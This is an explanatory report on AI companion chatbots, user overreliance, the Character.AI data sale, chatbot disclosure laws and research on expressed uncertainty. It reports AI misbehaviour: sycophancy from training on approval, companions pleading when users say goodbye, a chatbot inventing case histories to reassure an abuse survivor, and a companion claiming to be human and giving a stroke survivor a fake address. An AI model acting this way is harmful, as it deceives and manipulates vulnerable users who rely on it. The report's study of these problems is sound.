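Training on user approval or engagement could also produce clinging replies without anyone asking for them. If a company trained its model to favour replies that lead to longer conversations, the training would favour a hint that draws 3.6 more messages over a polite goodbye that draws 0.23, even if no employee had read either. In a similar accident, according to OpenAI, training on users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

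People also grow close to chatbots that companies did not build for companionship. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, some without meaning to. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers described in the article are using court documents and simulated conversations to study how these attachments grow.

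The best evidence of intent would be a company's own records. An instruction to delay goodbyes, or a target for how long users stay after saying one, would show that the company meant to keep them from leaving. The timing of the replies wouldn't prove intent, because training a chatbot to prolong conversations would also favour replies that discourage users from leaving.

Outside researchers could look for the cause of the pleading by running an app's underlying model without the company's instructions and with a neutral character. If the pleading stopped, the instructions or the character had probably caused it. If it continued, the training would be the more likely cause.

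Even if a chatbot's pleading with users began as a by-product, it becomes deliberate once the company notices it, sees that it raises usage and leaves it alone. De Freitas and colleagues published their results in 2025, so repeating their test now would show which apps have changed since.

### How a companion's advice comes to seem reliable

People who keep returning to a chatbot for comfort often ask it for advice as well. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and shared 75 of their chats.

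Some of their reasons for trusting the chatbot were sound. Eleven had checked what it told them, for example by comparing it with what a doctor had said. But 17 said their trust grew partly as they learned to shape its replies. One said that giving the chatbot specific instructions about its replies made it slightly easier to trust. Adding facts about a situation can improve the advice, but choosing the chatbot's tone only makes it more pleasant to read. Volpato and colleagues suggest that customising a chatbot may create a familiarity that feels like trust, even when the user hasn't weighed the risks of depending on it.

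In one of the chats, a participant who had cut off contact with an abusive relative was afraid that the relative would come to their home. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in the same situation, "none of which have been found or harassed by their abusers". The chatbot had no such case histories, and someone who believed it might take fewer precautions.

Several participants also thought that AI was objective because it isn't human. A companion can therefore seem both caring and impartial, and users may believe it for these reasons even though neither is a good one. Most participants said they stayed in control and judged the answers for themselves. However, people tend to say they check a chatbot's answers more carefully than they do according to records of their behavior.

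Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for similar behaviour in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out conversations that consisted only of roleplay. In 22 conversations, users treated the companion's personal advice as credible. In 13, they gave it authority over emotional judgements, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. One user discussing a possible breakup told the chatbot, in the researchers' paraphrase, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible."

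Nguyen and colleagues found signs of "emotional overreliance" in 63% of the conversations. They didn't check whether the chatbots' advice was right, so the figure doesn't show that users accepted wrong answers. The signs included treating the chatbot as a real companion, as when one user asked a character about its "life as a spy". The researchers stress that such behaviour isn't harmful in itself. They found harm connected with the AI relationship in 12 conversations, most often negative emotions or dependency, and could not tell whether reliance had caused it.

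Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed the signs, so an average is a poor guide to the most attached users. Many of the donated histories were also too short to show how trust develops in a long relationship. Among the 63 users whose chats had usable dates, half had histories that covered a few hours or less.

### When the company changes the companion

A user who depends on a companion chatbot also depends on the company not to change it. Boles describes how De Freitas and his team studied two updates to chatbots that people had grown attached to. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some felt rejected by their companion. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and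 less sycophantic.

The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some of the increase may have been ordinary complaints about a changed product, but posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed". Such words are not a diagnosis, and people who post on these forums are probably more devoted than most users.

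The reaction on the Replika forum was stronger, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. Advance notice may also have mattered, since OpenAI had announced GPT-5 beforehand and Replika's users had no warning.

After the protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. In the meantime, free users who missed the model had to pay to use it, so OpenAI could earn money from their attachment. This doesn't show that OpenAI had set out to create that attachment. A company that cared only about exploiting attachment would have had little reason to make its chatbot colder.

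The grief shows how much people valued the old model, but not that the old model was better for them. If GPT-5 flattered users less, the update that hurt them may also have given them more honest advice. The more attached a company lets users become to a sycophantic model, the more it will upset them when it corrects the sycophancy.

### Private conversations as company property

People confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot won't judge them or gossip. In the study by Volpato and colleagues, 17 of the 24 participants gave this kind of safety as a reason for using one. One participant thought a chatbot was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". Six participants worried about what the companies would do with their data, and eight thought the companies put profit or winning the AI race ahead of the public good. They were all still frequent users, so people can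 distrust a company and confide in its chatbot.

If a companion app company goes bankrupt, its users' confidences may be transferred to a buyer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, and the judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one.

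In November, Character.AI accepted an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the firm was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The judge let the bid open the auction only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that under the November contract, users would not have to consent again before their chats moved to the buyer, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

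The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They said that the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, and that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a court filing about a Character.AI "therapist" that consumer groups had tested. The chatbot told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", but its promise can't bind the company that stores the chat or the next owner. A user who believed it would have placed alignment trust in a character that had no control over the data. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled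 to collect the data behind its models.

Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won its app, brand and AI models in a bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.ai said user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale still needed approval from a Delaware court, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

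Excluding minors' data from the transfer answers the states' most urgent objection only if the company knows which users are minors. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still have their chats transferred. Excluding minors' data also doesn't protect adults who relied on the same promises.

Deleting everyone's chats would also hurt some users, because their companion would lose its record of them. Asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their history would respect either preference. It might also lower the sale price, since a buyer couldn't know in advance how many people would agree to a transfer.

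### The case for companionship

De Freitas, whose team documented the manipulative goodbyes, doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself. He told Boles that it can give people "a sense of security and support" and make them more resilient. His paper on those goodbyes cites his team's earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. As part of that earlier work, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week.

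Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot on emotional or social health after a month. That doesn't contradict the loneliness result, because they compared friendly chatbots with distant ones. Talking to any attentive chatbot might relieve loneliness. If so, a company could offer that benefit without making its chatbot relationship-seeking.

In *Generative Confidants*, 22 of the 24 participants described feeling better during or after their chats. One had tried a method the chatbot suggested for talking to a partner and said things had improved. The participants used chatbots every week, which people disappointed by them probably wouldn't do, so the study can't show how common such benefits are. Twelve participants also raised concerns such as flattery, addiction or isolation, and 13 had faced stigma or conflict over using AI for support.

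Nguyen and colleagues add that calling someone's reliance a problem assumes there is a proper way to seek support. One person in their study could not afford a therapist. An app that interrupted her whenever she seemed dependent might take away help she could not replace. Companions can also encourage people to seek human support, as hers did.

User choice is a good argument for letting adults have these relationships, even with a character they know to be jealous or needy. It is a poor defence of replies that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, because they have already chosen to leave. It doesn't justify selling the chats either, because users who choose to confide in a companion aren't choosing who will own the record.

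Developers point to the protections they have added. In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change that outsiders can check. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as saying it took "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. When the company announced the sale, its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards, but whether that happens depends on the buyer.

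Trying to keep users in a conversation may not be good business. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose a large share of their users over time, and Character.AI went bankrupt despite heavy use. A company that wants to retain users for longer might do better to let them end a conversation when they want to, as Flourish did in all 200 tests.

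## Laws that require chatbots to say they are not human

Someone who thinks she is texting another person may trust the replies for reasons that don't apply to a machine. Several of the first laws on companion chatbots deal with this mistake by requiring a notice that the chatbot is not human. The notice can correct that belief, but it doesn't include how often the chatbot is wrong, and many people grow close to a chatbot even though they know it is not human.

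### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition depends on what a system can do, not how its maker markets it, so the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship.

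The company must show a "clear and conspicuous" notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An app that openly advertises AI characters may therefore never have to show its adult users a notice.

The rules are stricter for users the company knows are under 18. The company must always tell them that they are talking to AI. During a continuing interaction, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes five times a day spends more than three hours with the chatbot but may never see this reminder.

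The law also bars companies from letting a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation, such as mislabelling a chatbot, can sue for an injunction, legal costs and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But someone who loses money by following wrong advice from a clearly labelled chatbot would have no claim under this law, because giving inaccurate advice does not violate it.

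### Stricter rules for minors from 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 the same week he vetoed a broader bill restricting children's access to AI companions, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). In September 2026 he signed a stricter law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named for a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law.

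The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, regulates how a chatbot behaves towards children. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, praising a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. By default, they must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

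Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, but their replacements do not start until 1 July. For those six months, neither statute will require the three-hour reminder, though the general notice and the suicide protocol will remain.

### New York's two laws

New York's first AI companion law has been in force since November 2025. It defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's law does. According to the New York State Senate, an AI companion is a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

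New York's notice reaches more people than California's. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies to tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes each evening would therefore see the notice 365 times a year in New York and perhaps never in California.

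The law also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement*.

A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human or feels emotions, implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, and engaging in flattery or sycophancy. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, except those limited to purposes such as customer service. It allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

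Some of these bans could make a chatbot less useful. One forbids a chatbot from using information about a minor's health that it learned in an earlier session. Read literally, this would stop an assistant from remembering a 16-year-old's penicillin allergy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) cites Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, who said that several categories are broad or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

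### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act covers both disclosure and manipulation. Under Article 50, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act scheduled this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. As in California, the exception could exempt many companion apps from giving any notice, because their users already know they are talking to AI.

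Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban covers techniques that have this effect whether or not the company intended it, so a regulator may not need to prove intent. But the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that pleads with users when they say goodbye may be manipulative without meeting that test, since keeping someone in a chat for another minute is rarely a significant harm. The case would be stronger if the chatbot kept a vulnerable user awake every night.

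Five Chinese government agencies issued rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Although they are called "interim measures", they are binding. The December 2025 draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on making emotional dependence a design goal.

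Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the final version of the regulation limits how models may behave and makes providers liable for violations. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies Article 10 as a design requirement. China therefore regulates the product itself as well as what users know about it. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the measures took effect.

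### Enforcement so far

When New York's first law took effect, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, promised to hold companies accountable, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). The largest state action since then relies on older consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under those laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, Levy reports. These general laws against deception may cover false claims about a chatbot's abilities, which a notice that it isn't human doesn't address.

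The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The inquiry does not appear to have produced a published report or an enforcement case yet.

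The FTC inquiry asks about much more than whether users know they are talking to AI. The resolution behind it covers how companies tell users about a chatbot's capabilities and possible harms, and how they test for those harms before and after release. The answers could show whether companies knew that users were overestimating their products.

In February 2026, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to look at older users too. They described a retired man named Wongbandue, whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

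### What a reminder can change

Wongbandue's case is the best argument for disclosure, because he thought the chatbot was human, and a notice states that it isn't. His case also shows a weakness in SB 243, which requires a notice when a chatbot might mislead people but doesn't forbid the chatbot from contradicting that notice in its next message. The new California and New York laws restrict chatbots' claims to be human only when the user is a minor, so they would not have covered him.

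Most people in the experiments described earlier knew they were talking to AI, so they would learn less from a notice. The nearest evidence comes from the studies of labels. An AI label made people feel somewhat less close to their conversation partner, but warning labels on sycophantic chatbots did not reduce the chatbots' influence.

A notice may therefore weaken closeness a little, but there is less reason to expect it to change what people do. None of these experiments tested a reminder repeated every three hours, or one shown to someone who had used the same companion for months. Regular users may also stop reading a daily notice of something they already know, just as operators come to ignore false alarms.

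A reminder that made users more doubtful might still not help them. The hypothetical user who accepted all 100 answers from an assistant that was right 70 times scored 70. If a reminder led her to reject one answer in ten at random, she would on average throw out seven right answers and three wrong ones. If she then found the right answer to half of the three questions the assistant had got wrong, her score would fall to 64.5, because the reminder doesn't help her choose which answers to doubt. In medicine, an AI label lowered people's ratings of advice that a doctor had checked, so a notice could also add to under-trust.

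Reminders might also hurt isolated people. Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard. Someone who turns to one because she has nobody else may take the reminder to mean that nobody heard her. New York's three-hour reminder is timed without regard to the conversation, so it could appear just as a user is describing suicidal thoughts. Unlike the crisis referral, the reminder alone gives that person nowhere else to turn.

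The reminder could also have the opposite effect. Users who confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person might find the reminder reassuring and disclose more.

Supporters of the laws accept that people usually know what they are talking to. But New York Assemblymember Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that "you start to treat it like it is a human". He argued that a reminder interrupts the process by which some users develop feelings for the chatbot. On this view, the reminder is meant to break the habit of treating the chatbot as human, so it can be useful even if it tells users something they already know.

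It is plausible that reminders weaken attachment, and the effect of the AI label on closeness gives this some support. But a user who feels less attached may still believe a wrong answer. The argument is also stronger for new relationships than for those that have lasted a year. For a lonely user, a reminder that suggested contacting a particular friend might interrupt the habit while giving her someone else to turn to. Researchers could test this by randomly giving new users of companion chatbots the standard notice, a notice with such a suggestion, or no notice, then tracking their loneliness and their acceptance of wrong answers for several months.

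### Users' beliefs and companies' incentives

A company that displays a notice every three hours can still earn more when people stay longer. Other rules make it harder to profit from users' attachment, but most protect only minors and had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Rule | Where | In force in December 2026? | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | California, New York, EU | Yes | What users believe they are talking to |
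| Ban on claiming emotions, for minors | California, New York | No, starts in 2027 | What users believe the chatbot feels |
| Limits on flattery, for minors | California, New York | No, starts in 2027 | How the company may win approval |
| Default time limits and no push notifications, for minors | California | No, starts in July 2027 | How much use the company can encourage |
| Ban on selling minors' chatbot data | California | No, starts in July 2027 | What the company can earn from confidences |
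| Ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | EU | Yes | Which techniques the company may use |

Research best supports the limits on flattery, since users trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, even when they are wrong. Turning off memory may do less than legislators hope, since in the month-long trial a chatbot with memory seemed only slightly more like a friend than one without it.

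Adam's Law also directly limits making money from a child's attachment by forbidding a chatbot from asking a child to spend money to keep the relationship going. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, so the total penalty grows with the number of children. New York's first law instead sets a maximum of $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year for a single continuing violation. A large company could afford that, although a court order to stop would be harder for it to withstand.

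Outsiders will have difficulty checking whether companies comply. Adam's Law requires independent audits, but not until 2029, and it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption probably covers many makers of companion apps, including some whose income depends most on users' attachment.

The main protections for adults in California and New York will still be the notice that a chatbot is not human and the crisis protocol. Neither makes long conversations less profitable for companies, and none of the four state laws requires a company to tell users how often its chatbot is wrong.

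## Assistants that say when they are unsure

A notice that a chatbot isn't human applies equally to all its replies. An assistant that said "I'm not sure" before only some answers could also show users which ones to check. This works only if users act on these warnings and the warnings appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Doubt in the first person

An early test, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could answer from memory. Participants could look anything up, and most also saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

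One group saw AI answers with no expressions of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
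|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person expressions of doubt made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two wordings. The only clear difference was in how willing people were to use the assistant.

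Within each group, however, impersonal doubt reduced agreement more than first-person doubt did. Agreement fell from 84.7% on answers without doubt to 70.9% on answers with impersonal doubt, but only from 79.5% to 73.4% when the doubt was in the first person, a drop that was not statistically significant. People in the impersonal group agreed with answers that expressed no doubt slightly more often than people who saw only plain answers. They may have taken the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence, though a difference that small could be chance.

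The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the AI was no more likely to be wrong when it expressed doubt. The doubt could still help because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people could search for better ones. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, the share of people who said they had done their own internet search rose from 23% to 34%.

Expressing doubt at random would make users less accurate if the assistant were more reliable than the one in this experiment. Here, first-person doubt raised users' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. Impersonal doubt raised it by 15 points and lowered it by 12. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right nine times in ten, random doubt would lower their accuracy on the answers that carried it by about 2 points with first-person wording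 and 9 with impersonal wording.

The people without AI had the highest accuracy and took less time than those who saw plain answers. Nearly all of them (93%) searched the internet, compared with 19% of the plain-answer group. But their advantage in accuracy also depends on how often the AI was wrong. Plain answers raised accuracy from 78% to 89% when they were right and lowered it from 65% to 33% when they were wrong. By those figures, plain answers would have raised overall accuracy if the AI had been right more than about three quarters of the time.

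When assistants said they were unsure, people acted differently, but their view of how trustworthy the assistants were didn't detectably change. Warning labels on sycophantic chatbots changed how trustworthy people thought the chatbots were but didn't detectably change what people did, perhaps because a label doesn't show which answer to look up.

### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

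In a real assistant, doubt should depend on the chance of a mistake, and language models have some information about that. A model choosing among four options assigns a probability to each, and researchers treat the probability of the option it picks as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches them. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025.)

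In the first part of the study, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence in two ways. The first was expected calibration error, the average gap between believed and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

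expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a user thinks that 60 answers are each 90% likely to be correct and another 40 are each 60% likely to be correct. In fact, 70% of the first group and 65% of the second are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The user overrates the first group and slightly underrates the second, but the two gaps don't cancel out because the formula uses only their sizes.

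The error also depends on how researchers group the answers. If they put all 100 in one group, the average belief is 78% and the actual accuracy is 68%, so the error falls to 0.10 although nothing about the user has changed. Someone with a low error also may not know which answers to doubt, like the earlier user who accepted 70 answers at random.

The second measure tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The models' confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while users' estimates scored about 59% or 60%. Users' estimates also had a larger calibration error, which on the multiple-choice questions was mainly because users overestimated how accurate the answers were.

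### Why longer explanations are more convincing

In the second part, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. A bare answer was about nine words long, and a typical long explanation was 64 to 115, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right.

The extra words gave reasons for the answer but no reliable clue to whether it was correct. A model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Most participants lacked the knowledge to test that argument, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that they relied on simple cues such as length. The researchers also suggest that models write long explanations because developers train them on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

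Each explanation in this part described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. An earlier trivia study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), shows how sensitive people can be to the exact phrase. Participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's".

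Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They went back to the existing ratings and kept only those where the wording happened to match, rather than giving matched explanations to a new group of people. In this selection, users' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first part.

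But matched wording didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. Participants in the medical experiment could search the internet, which may be why doubt improved their accuracy.

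### When doubt stops being useful

The table below shows why it matters which answers an assistant marks as unsure and how the user responds. It assumes an invented assistant that gets 80 of 100 answers right. As in the earlier example, a user who rejects answers corrects half of the wrong ones and loses all of the right ones. A user who looks an answer up gets it right 90% of the time.

| Where the assistant expresses doubt | Doubtful answers that are wrong | Score if the user rejects doubtful answers | Score if the user looks them up |
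|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 80 | 80 |
| On 20 answers, mostly errors | 16 of 20 | 84 | 94 |
| On 20 answers at random | 4 of 20 | 66 | 82 |
| On every answer | 20 of 100 | 10 | 90 |

If the assistant expresses doubt about every answer, a user who trusts those doubts rejects 80 right answers, which is complete underreliance. A user who looks everything up does well but has to do 100 searches, so the assistant saves her no work. Many people would probably start to ignore the doubt and score 80 again.

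If an assistant expresses doubt at random, its doubt doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It does a lot of harm if people respond by rejecting answers and may help slightly if they respond by checking them. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, so check this on the official page" might therefore work better than "I'm not sure" alone, although none of these studies tested it.

### How well current models know when they are wrong

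Models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give the probability that each answer was right. Each model's score was the average squared gap between this probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

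Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, but it is small, and larger models from the same generation consistently did better. The score depends on accuracy as well as honest confidence, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone.

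Models can misjudge their own abilities much more on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 as unsuitable, leaving 87. On average, the model forecast a 62% chance of success, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its expected calibration error was 0.51.

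The forecasts were still useful for ranking problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The model's selection of problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, because choosing problems with high forecasts tends to favor those whose forecasts are too high. Forecasting success on an open problem is also different from judging a finished answer.

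Sometimes stated confidence doesn't even help rank answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. If a company sent only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, then for three of those models, the reviewed answers would tend to be right more often than the unreviewed ones. This was one unusual task, so it doesn't show that these models' confidence is useless elsewhere.

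Newer models also make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found many high-confidence wrong answers under every scoring method it tried, though the share depended on the method.

A model can also decline to answer instead of answering with a warning. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, which implies it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. So when it didn't give a correct answer, it was wrong more often than it declined.

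Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%.

Developers face the same trade-off in training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) explains that teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it say so even when it knows the answer, while training it only on correct answers encourages it to guess. Rewarding models for expressing uncertainty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

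### Prompts that make people think first

A designer can also try to make users more careful without relying on the model's confidence. A "cognitive forcing function" makes people think before they can go on, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five work tasks. Three of the tasks contained deliberate errors. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's assumptions. The other asked how the result would change if a step were different. Some participants got both prompts and some got neither.

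The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But it did significantly better than only the "what if" question, and not significantly better than no prompt. People rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although the group that used it had the highest overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the conclusion. In this analysis, the odds of accurate feedback for people who had the assumptions prompt were less than half those for people who had no prompt. However, compared with the raw results, it reverses the order of all four groups and makes people look more accurate, rather than less, on the tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted mistakes instead of correct feedback. If so, it would support the prompt, but the paper doesn't mention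 this possibility.

Earlier results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing prompts have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. But three such prompts failed to reduce it in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those less inclined to think hard. In another set of studies, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

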